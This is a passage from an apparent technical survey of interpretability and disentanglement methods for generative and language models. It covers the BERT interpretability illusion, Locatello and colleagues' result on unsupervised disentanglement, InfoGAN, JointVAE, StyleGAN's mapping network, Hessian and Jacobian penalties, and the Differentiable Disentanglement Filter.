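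Wu and colleagues also used their single channels, InterFaceGAN and GANSpace to change gender, grey hair and lipstick by equal amounts, and averaged the resulting changes in all other attributes. The single channels had the smallest side effects in all three cases. All three attributes have a good channel, so the result doesn't extend to the ten attributes without one. The classifiers also make mistakes. The lipstick classifier, for example, may miss strong lipstick on a man, so the comparison uses changes in its score rather than whether it detects lipstick.

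Searching the larger space for values of *s* that reproduce a photograph gives a closer likeness than searching for *w*, but edits then look less natural, because the search can return combinations that the generator never produces by itself. Wu and colleagues got better edits by training a network to estimate *s* and then searching only briefly.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

A common way to interpret a unit in a language model is to read the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using 624,712 sentences from one set of Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and one set of novels. They used the smaller BERT without further training and represented each sentence by the last layer's vector for the marker that opens it. They call each of this vector's 768 coordinates a neuron.

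In the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things such as a document or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Someone who used only one collection would have found a clear interpretation of the neuron, but it would have failed on the next collection.

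To see how common this is, two people at a time looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values on one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% |

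The BERT neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, unlike in AlexNet, where a random rotation removed most of the matches. Two differences could explain the contrast. First, AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each unit, while BERT's layers mostly add their results to a running vector without applying such a function to its coordinates. These coordinates would not count as neurons in the terminology of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Second, AlexNet's overlap score uses every picture and labels fixed in advance, while the people reading BERT's sentences saw ten examples and could name any pattern.

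Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of the sentence vectors. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier can separate them with high accuracy. In each region, the sentences furthest along a given direction tend to be close together, and neighbouring sentences have similar topics. The top ten therefore share a theme even if the direction has no meaning of its own. Consistent with this, top sentences were more similar to their nearest neighbours in the full space when people had found a pattern than when they had not. Annotators may also have seen some patterns that were not there, since one found patterns in 56% of cases and another in 92%.

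A few unusual sentences contribute to the illusion but aren't its only cause. In the Quora collection, the most isolated 1% of sentences filled 48% of the top-ten places, but the illusion remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them.

Some neurons are consistently related to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences by a neuron's value into five equal groups and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection of sentences, but only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four collections. That is still far more than expected, because chance would almost never produce the same trend in all four. But many of the most consistent words were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which are hard to notice in a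 list of ten sentences.

### Whether interventions avoid the illusion

The illusion can also occur in PG-GAN. In *GAN Dissection*'s human evaluation, raters labelled one unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 pictures, but across 1,000 pictures it was mostly active on ceilings. The raters rejected five labels, all because of mismatches like this. Such mismatches were rare, partly because a PG-GAN that draws living rooms draws nothing else, so a random sample of its pictures covers the same range as any later sample. BERT, however, may process text unlike anything in the collection a researcher chose.

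Switching units off removes the dependence on top examples, because it measures how much of an object disappears over a random sample of pictures. The experiment shows that the tree units help to draw trees, but not that they do nothing else, since the score counts only the pixels of the chosen object and the labelling network can only count objects it has labels for. One unit in the living-room model always drew white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, which the network had no label for. The comparison of side effects in StyleGAN is stricter on this point because it also scores all the other attributes.

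An experiment that intervenes on BERT would need to cover several kinds of text, just as reading top examples does, because changing neuron 221 could affect BERT's predictions differently for questions about songs than for sentences from novels. Even within one image generator, the effect of a change can depend heavily on the setting. The same change to the door units draws a door on a wall but nothing in the sky.

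Researchers also disagree about interventions on learned directions. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that methods that search for a subspace and replace its contents can create their own interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition, and that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

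### Units or directions

The distinction between units and directions is not always sharp. *GAN Dissection* searches for causal units by giving each of 512 units a weight. Together, these weights define a direction in the space of units, and keeping only the top 20 makes that direction sparse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for single neurons, directions and the elements of sparse autoencoders, and evaluates explanations of all three in one framework.

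How well single neurons match concepts probably depends on the network's design. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) treats alignment with the neurons' axes as one case of a more general effect, in which activations line up with whatever directions the network's functions single out. If so, neurons are a natural place to look for concepts in PG-GAN's middle layers, but the coordinates of BERT's sentence vectors are a poorer choice.

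Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, argue for using directions rather than single neurons, because a concept may be spread over several neurons and a neuron may respond to several concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders on two image-recognition networks, CLIP and DINOv2. To test a direction, they changed its value in the autoencoder's code, rebuilt the network's vector, and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that the edit was the only difference. In networks that label the parts of a picture, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" and leave the rest of the scene intact. This shows that such directions can control a concept, but not that they do so better than single neurons, which weren't given the same test.

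Sparse elements also need checking on more than a few examples. Stevens and colleagues found an element in CLIP that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. When they searched DINOv2 for an equivalent, they found an element that was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps.

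## Training a network so that its concepts come apart

The methods described so far look for concepts in an already trained network. Researchers can also change the network's design or training objective so that each coordinate of its code controls one concept. Most of this work concerns images, because it is easy to vary a coordinate and see how the image changes. A theorem from 2018 limits what these changes can achieve without labels.

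### Why unlabelled data are not enough

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) assume that some process turns random values of independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, into a picture. They prove that infinitely many other sets of factors, in which each factor mixes all the original ones, would give the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a method that receives only the pictures cannot tell which set is right.

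The idea is easiest to see with two factors that follow independent Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $z_1$ be size and $z_2$ brightness, and define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2} \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Since $u_1^2+u_2^2 = z_1^2+z_2^2$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent Gaussians. As with PG-GAN's codes, a second generator that undoes the rotation would produce the same collection of pictures from *u*. A method that recovers size and brightness perfectly from this collection would give the same answer if the pictures had come from the second generator. That answer would be wrong, because changing either size or brightness changes both $u_1$ and $u_2$.

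ICA avoids this symmetry when the data are not Gaussian, but only because it assumes that concepts mix linearly. The theorem also allows nonlinear mixtures. Suppose size and brightness are independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair as before, and turn the results back into percentiles. This again gives two independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A picture with size 0.50 and brightness 0.84 gets the new values 0.76 and 0.76. Raising only its size, to 0.84, changes both new values, to 0.92 and 0.50.

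A network may still learn to separate concepts despite the theorem, because its design may favour some solutions and real data may have structure that singles out the right one. But without labels, a method can succeed only if its built-in assumptions favour one solution and that solution happens to match the data.

### Twelve thousand autoencoders

Locatello and colleagues also tested the six leading methods of the time, all versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder turns a picture into a mean and a spread for each number in a code, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from a code drawn at random using those means and spreads. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt picture and codes that stray from a standard Gaussian. The six methods add to or strengthen the second penalty in different ways, mostly to make the numbers in the code independent.

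Locatello and colleagues trained each method on seven sets of simple pictures with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points (seeds). This produced more than 12,000 models, all with the same network design and a code of ten numbers. They scored the models with six published measures of disentanglement, all of which require the true factors.

The method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the other 41%. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. No method was consistently the best, though each might have done better with settings outside the six the researchers fixed in advance.

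Luck would matter less if one could recognise a good run. But quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the best setting on one data set and using it on another. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a model picked at random:

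| | Same data set, new seed | Another data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure of disentanglement | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Another measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Someone with a new collection of unlabelled pictures is in the right-hand column, where the advantage over a random choice is small.

The penalties made the numbers in the randomly drawn codes less correlated. However, researchers normally represent a picture by the encoder's means, and for most methods a stronger penalty made the means more correlated. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably allow a classifier to learn the factors from fewer examples, though Locatello and colleagues caution that this might change with models that separate concepts more successfully.

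Part of the difficulty is that researchers don't agree on what to measure. Five of the six measures were correlated, but the strength of the correlation varied with the data set. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, concludes that what counts as disentangled can differ from one measure to another.

### What a few labels add

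Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, recommend using more than unlabelled data, for example a few labels or pictures in known groups. Even weak information like this can distinguish the original code from the rotated one. Suppose we have pairs of pictures and know that the two pictures in each pair differ in only one factor. If they differ in size, only $z_1$ changes in the original code, while both $u_1$ and $u_2$ change in the rotated one. A method that requires exactly one coordinate to change within each pair would reject the rotated code, even without a label identifying the factor as size.

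*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier methods that use such information. Two hold part of the code fixed for pictures known to match in some factors. Another uses consecutive video frames, which need no manual grouping because most things in a scene change little from one frame to the next.

Labels for one factor can also help with the others. *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement* (2019) cites a 2015 experiment on handwritten digits in which giving the network each digit's identity led to much better codes for the continuous factors. The network no longer had to infer the digit while learning how the handwriting varied. If several runs differ mainly by luck, as in the results on random seeds, a small labelled set may also be enough to choose the best one.

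### InfoGAN

InfoGAN tries to avoid the need for labels by making assumptions about the factors. It splits a GAN's input into ordinary noise *z* and a short code *c*, whose form the researcher chooses. For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used a *c* with one categorical variable, which had ten equally likely values, and two continuous variables between −1 and 1. Their *z* had 62 variables.

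An ordinary GAN could ignore *c* and make all its pictures from the noise. InfoGAN prevents this with an additional network, *Q*, which receives the generated picture *x* and estimates the code behind it. Training rewards the generator and *Q* together for a high value of

$$L_I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(c \mid x)\right] + H(c)$$

where *H*(*c*) is the entropy of the code, log 10 or 2.30 for ten equally likely categories. If the picture gives no clue about the category, *Q* can do no better than assign each category a probability of 0.1. The first term is then −2.30 and the total is zero. If *Q* always identifies the category with certainty, the total is 2.30. $L_I$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and picture, which measures how much the picture reveals about the code. In the experiment it soon reached 2.30.

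The ten categories came to match the ten digits, and using them as a digit classifier gave an error rate of 5%. One continuous code rotated the digit and the other changed its width. On CelebA, Chen and colleagues used ten codes with ten categories each and found codes for head pose, glasses, hairstyle and emotion.

The mutual-information term makes the generator use the codes, but it doesn't determine what each code controls. For example, invertibly mixing rotation and width into two new numbers preserves their information about the picture. The network separates the digits from the handwriting largely because the researchers supplied a code with ten categories, correctly assuming that the data contains ten digits.

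For 3D faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues ran InfoGAN five times with random starts and, for each factor, showed the run that looked most like earlier results from labelled data. They also used different training settings for different factors. The pictures show that InfoGAN can find head pose and lighting, but someone without labelled results for comparison would not know which run to keep.

### JointVAE

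*Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations* (Dupont, 2018) builds the same distinction between categories and continuous factors into a VAE. The method starts from the β-VAE, one of the six methods in the large experiment. The β-VAE has only continuous codes, and on handwritten digits it failed to separate the digit from the writing style over a wide range of settings.

Adding a code with categories was not enough, because the network ignored it and stored everything in the continuous codes. JointVAE therefore fixes how much information each kind of code should hold. Let $K_z$ and $K_c$ measure how far the continuous and discrete codes for a picture typically depart from their default distributions. These quantities are upper limits on the information that the codes contain about the picture. Training maximises

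$$\text{reconstruction quality} \;-\; \gamma\,|K_z - C_z| \;-\; \gamma\,|K_c - C_c|$$

where the targets $C_z$ and $C_c$ rise gradually during training. With a large $\gamma$, the network can't leave the discrete code empty without paying a penalty. For ten categories, Dupont sets the final $C_c$ to the maximum the code can hold, which is again log 10. (A category cannot change by a small amount, as training requires, so JointVAE uses a smooth approximation in which a picture can belong partly to several categories.)

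On digits, the categories matched the digits, apart from some confusion between similar ones such as 5 and 8. Continuous codes controlled slant, width and stroke thickness. On CelebA, continuous codes controlled age, background colour and the direction of the face, and the ten categories became ten facial identities. Dupont notes that identity is not necessarily discrete, but the network had to use the categorical code for something.

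JointVAE scored 0.69 for disentanglement on a standard set of drawn shapes, below the β-VAE at 0.73 and FactorVAE at 0.82. The shapes have one discrete factor and four continuous ones, so a discrete code helps less with them than with digits.

JointVAE also assumes that the discrete and continuous factors are independent. *Discond-VAE* (2020) argues that the size of a moustache depends on gender, so a continuous code that is independent of gender can't represent it properly. It proposes two kinds of continuous code, one shared by all categories and one that can depend on the category. The same problem arises with beards in PG-GAN, because most training objectives of this kind treat independence as a sign of separate concepts, and many real concepts are correlated.

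### StyleGAN's second code

StyleGAN handles correlated concepts by using a code, *w*, that need not follow a fixed distribution. A mapping network computes *w* from *z* and can leave a gap in *w* where the photographs lack a combination, such as long hair on men, so the directions for hair and gender can stay straight. Karras and colleagues expect training to straighten the directions for concepts in *w*, because realistic pictures should be easier to generate from a code that separates the concepts.

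Karras and colleagues introduced two measures to test this, path length and separability. Path length measures how much the picture changes when the code moves a very small step along the path between two random codes. If the concepts follow curves in the space of codes, features that neither of the two endpoint faces has may appear and vanish along the way, which makes the path longer. Separability uses classifiers for 40 face attributes. For each attribute, the researchers generated 200,000 faces, dropped the half on which the classifier was least certain, and fitted a linear boundary to the remaining codes. They calculated how much uncertainty about the attribute remains after knowing which side of the boundary a code is on, added this up over the attributes, and took the exponential, so a perfect score is 1.

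They trained both StyleGAN and an improved PG-GAN on the varied faces of FFHQ, with and without a mapping network:

| Generator | Code measured | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved PG-GAN | *z* | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Improved PG-GAN with mapping network | *z* | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Improved PG-GAN with mapping network | *w* | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN without mapping network | *z* | 283.5 | 9.88 |
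| StyleGAN | *w* | 234.0 | 3.79 |

Adding a mapping network to PG-GAN produced a better latent space, *w*, but made the input space, *z*, much worse. Once the image network no longer uses *z* directly, training does little to keep *z* orderly. In StyleGAN, most of the improvement in separability comes from the mapping network, but most of the improvement in path length occurs even without it.

Path length also depends on more than how well concepts are separated. StyleGAN receives separate random noise for details such as the placement of individual hairs. When Karras and colleagues left this noise out of an earlier version, path length in *w* rose from 200.5 to 446.2, while separability hardly changed (from 3.54 to 3.61). Without the noise, the generator probably has to derive these details from the code, so even a tiny change in the code rearranges the hair.

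Separability gives little weight to rare attributes. If 2% of faces have an attribute and the boundary misses all of them, the attribute adds only about 0.1 to the sum, while an equally useless boundary for an attribute that half the faces have adds 0.69. This may be one reason why *w* scores well even though its age direction still adds eyeglasses. Rotating the code changes neither score, so the scores measure whether the space contains suitable directions, not whether single coordinates match concepts.

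### Penalties on the generator's derivatives

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, want the coordinates themselves to match concepts. Their criterion is that the effect of changing one coordinate should not depend on the values of the others. Let *G* be one output of the generator, such as the brightness of a pixel. The criterion holds if the mixed second derivatives are zero, so training adds the penalty

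$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j}\right)^2$$

The mixed derivative is 1 for $G = z_1 z_2$, where the effect of $z_1$ grows with $z_2$, and 0 for $G = z_1 + z_2^2$. The penalty for the whole image is the largest penalty for any single output.

Calculating all these derivatives would be slow, so the program uses a few extra pictures to estimate how large the mixed ones are. Let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives and *v* a random list of +1s and −1s. With two coordinates, $v^\top H v$ equals $H_{11}+H_{22}+2H_{12}$ if the signs agree and $H_{11}+H_{22}-2H_{12}$ if they differ. Its variance over random choices of *v* is therefore $4H_{12}^2$, which is zero only if the mixed derivative is zero. The program estimates $v^\top H v$ from the pictures at *z*, $z+0.1v$ and $z-0.1v$, and two random choices of *v* are usually enough.

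Peebles and colleagues applied the penalty to PG-GANs with codes of 12 numbers instead of the usual 512. They trained one on 50,000 photographs of shoes and 50,000 outline drawings. Before they added the penalty, no coordinate switched cleanly between the two kinds of picture. After further training with it, the sixth coordinate produced drawings when it was negative and photographs when it was positive. On rendered scenes with one object that varied in colour, shape and position, six coordinates controlled these factors and the other six had almost no effect. With two objects and ten factors, the separation was incomplete. One coordinate changed the colour of both objects, although their colours were independent in the training pictures.

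The penalty encourages unused coordinates because a coordinate with no effect has no mixed derivatives. This is useful if the code has more coordinates than the data have factors, but it can also make the generator drop real variation.

The criterion also misses linear mixtures. The first layer in the earlier example of SeFa, the method that reads directions from a generator's weights, multiplied the code by

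$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

All second derivatives of such a layer are zero, so the Hessian Penalty is also zero and leaves the layer's coordinates unchanged. SeFa would replace them with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Wei, Shi and colleagues, in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021), propose a penalty that does detect this mixture. It requires the changes that two coordinates produce in a layer's output to be perpendicular:

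$$\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_j} = 0$$

In the example, the two coordinates change the output by (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose dot product is 6. Training would therefore push the coordinates towards SeFa's directions, where the dot product is zero. SeFa applies this condition to the first layer of a finished generator, while the new penalty applies it to many layers during training. An ambiguity remains when two concepts change the output by equal amounts at right angles. Their sum and difference do so too, so the penalty is the same for a gender direction as for one that represents femaleness minus adulthood.

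Wei and colleagues compared the methods on PG-GANs with 12-number codes. Their separation score reflects how well a classifier identifies which coordinate changed between two pictures. The second number in each cell is FID, a standard measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better.

| Method | Shoes and outlines | One object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PG-GAN | 15.5 / 10.8 | 27.2 / 3.8 | 25.5 / 5.5 |
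| InfoGAN | 15.6 / 10.4 | 28.7 / 2.9 | 27.9 / 4.2 |
| SeFa, after training | 24.1 / 10.8 | 58.4 / 3.8 | 30.9 / 5.5 |
| Hessian Penalty | 28.6 / 17.3 | 71.3 / 6.1 | 42.9 / 7.1 |
| Perpendicular changes | 32.3 / 16.1 | 76.9 / 4.9 | 48.8 / 10.7 |

InfoGAN's term barely improved on plain PG-GAN. Both penalties separated the coordinates better but made the pictures less realistic. SeFa left the pictures unchanged and achieved more than 60% of the best penalty's improvement with one object, but less than a quarter with two. Choosing better axes after training can therefore replace much of the special training when the data are simple, but not when several objects vary at once. On a set of drawn shapes, with a simpler GAN, SeFa scored 48.6, the Hessian Penalty 48.5, and the new penalty 54.7.

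These figures come from the inventors of the newest method. A change can be easy to recognise and still combine two concepts, so the score has the same weakness as Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor. The scenes are also far simpler than photographs of people.

Both penalties can also be used to find directions in a generator that is already trained, and their inventors did this with BigGAN, a much larger network. Work on diffusion models, such as SliderSpace (2025) and ELROND (2026), also starts from a trained model. This avoids retraining a large image generator, but these methods can only find directions that the model already has.

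### One concept per filter

In an ordinary GAN, some of the generator's channels match objects and many do not. In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2022) add a training objective that makes every channel in one layer draw a particular part of the picture, such as the mouth or the hair. They call these channels filters.

During training, the method groups the filters by where in the picture they are active. It then pushes each filter towards the average activity of its own group and away from the regions of the other groups. A further term is meant to keep the pictures realistic. With 24 groups, the 512 filters of one layer covered 11 recognisable parts of the face, although nobody had labelled these parts for the network.

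To test the filters, Li and colleagues exchanged one part between two faces by swapping the activity of the corresponding filters. Ten volunteers then judged which of four faces the new part came from. For a StyleGAN trained this way, they were right 84% of the time for mouths, 82% for chins and 64% for eyes, where guessing would give 25%. The better of two earlier methods reached 56%, 46% and 45%. Exchanging the mouth also had little effect on the rest of the picture, which changed only 6% as much per pixel as the mouth did, compared with 19% for that earlier method.

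The method made the pictures less realistic. Their distance from real photographs rose by 46% for StyleGAN (from 12.9 to 18.8) and by 36% for BigGAN (from 41.8 to 56.7), although Li and colleagues describe the loss of realism as small.

The grouping depends on location, so it suits portraits, where the mouth is always in about the same place. It would work less well for churches, which can stand anywhere in the picture. It also can't give age or gender its own filter, because these affect the whole face. In StyleGAN, exchanging a part changes only its shape, because later layers control most of the colour.

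### The Differentiable Disentanglement Filter

Barzdins and Sidorovics propose a component that one could insert into any network, for language or for images, and that needs neither labels nor an extra term in the training objective. Their Differentiable Disentanglement Filter takes a vector *x* from one layer and passes a vector *y* of the same length to the next:

$$h = \max(0,\; W_1x + b) \qquad y = W_2h$$

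The weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ are random and stay fixed, while the network around them is trained as usual. The biases *b* are small random negative numbers. After training, each unit of *h* is supposed to stand for one concept. The requirement that *h* be non-negative comes from SPINE, the sparse autoencoder for word vectors, whose success prompted the work.

The reasoning relies on random vectors in a high-dimensional space being nearly perpendicular. Suppose each row of $W_1$ has 256 numbers and length 1. If *x* equals the third row, its dot product with that row is 1, and its dot products with the other rows are typically about ±0.06. With a bias of −0.3, the third unit has a value of 0.7 and nearly all the others are zero. If *x* is the sum of the third and seventh rows, those two units are active. The layers before the filter can therefore learn to switch on any small set of units, and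 the negative bias removes the accidental overlaps.

A network could give each concept its own unit in this way, but nothing in the objective penalises a code in which every concept activates dozens of units. Training can also make the threshold less effective. If the earlier layers make *x* ten times as long, accidental overlaps of 0.06 become 0.6, which is enough to overcome a bias of −0.3, and the later layers can compensate for the larger values. SPINE, by contrast, explicitly penalises codes with too many active units.

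Barzdins and Sidorovics tested the filter on a Generative Query Network, which receives several views of a simple 3D room and draws the room from a new viewpoint. The network summarises the views in a vector of 256 numbers. They placed the filter, which also has 256 hidden units, between this vector and the part of the network that draws the room. They trained one network with the filter and one without for 400,000 steps, which took about a week on a workstation. Both networks drew rooms of similar quality.

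They changed one hidden unit at a time in the networks with and without the filter. Without the filter, a single unit typically altered several features at once. With it, they distinguished three kinds of unit. The first kind acts as a switch. Above a certain value, one unit makes the floor yellow, another makes the walls orange and a third makes an object purple, and raising the value further has no effect. Another switch makes the object appear or disappear. The second kind gradually changes a few features together. For example, lowering one unit removes a ball, while raising it changes the ball's colour and shape and adds a second object. The third kind has no visible effect.

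A unit for "yellow floor" represents only one value of a factor, floor colour. Changing the floor from yellow to another colour would presumably involve at least one more unit. This would lower the score on several of the measures that Locatello and colleagues used, because those measures depend on whether a single coordinate captures each factor.

The evidence is also thin. Barzdins and Sidorovics illustrate seven of the 256 units and don't report how many are of each kind. They assessed all the pictures by eye, without a score or independent judges. They report that units with a single effect became more common during training, but give no figures. Because they compared only one network of each type, the difference could also be due to the random starting point. In Locatello and colleagues' autoencoders, the starting point accounted for 41% of the variance in scores.

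Even if the improvement is real, its cause is uncertain. The filter applies a ReLU to its hidden units, which can by itself encourage concepts to line up with units. Barzdins and Sidorovics acknowledge that the ReLU explains part of what they saw, since lowering a unit that is already at zero cannot distort the picture. They did not compare the filter with an ordinary trained layer with a ReLU in the same place, which would show whether the fixed random weights and negative biases contribute anything. They also tried only one filter size, although they expect a smaller filter to have fewer duplicate units.

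The paper doesn't test the filter on word2vec, BERT or PG-GAN, and tests on language were still under way in 2019. Testing it on BERT would require training the model with the filter in place, not just reading vectors out of the published model, because the layers on either side of the filter have to learn to work with it.
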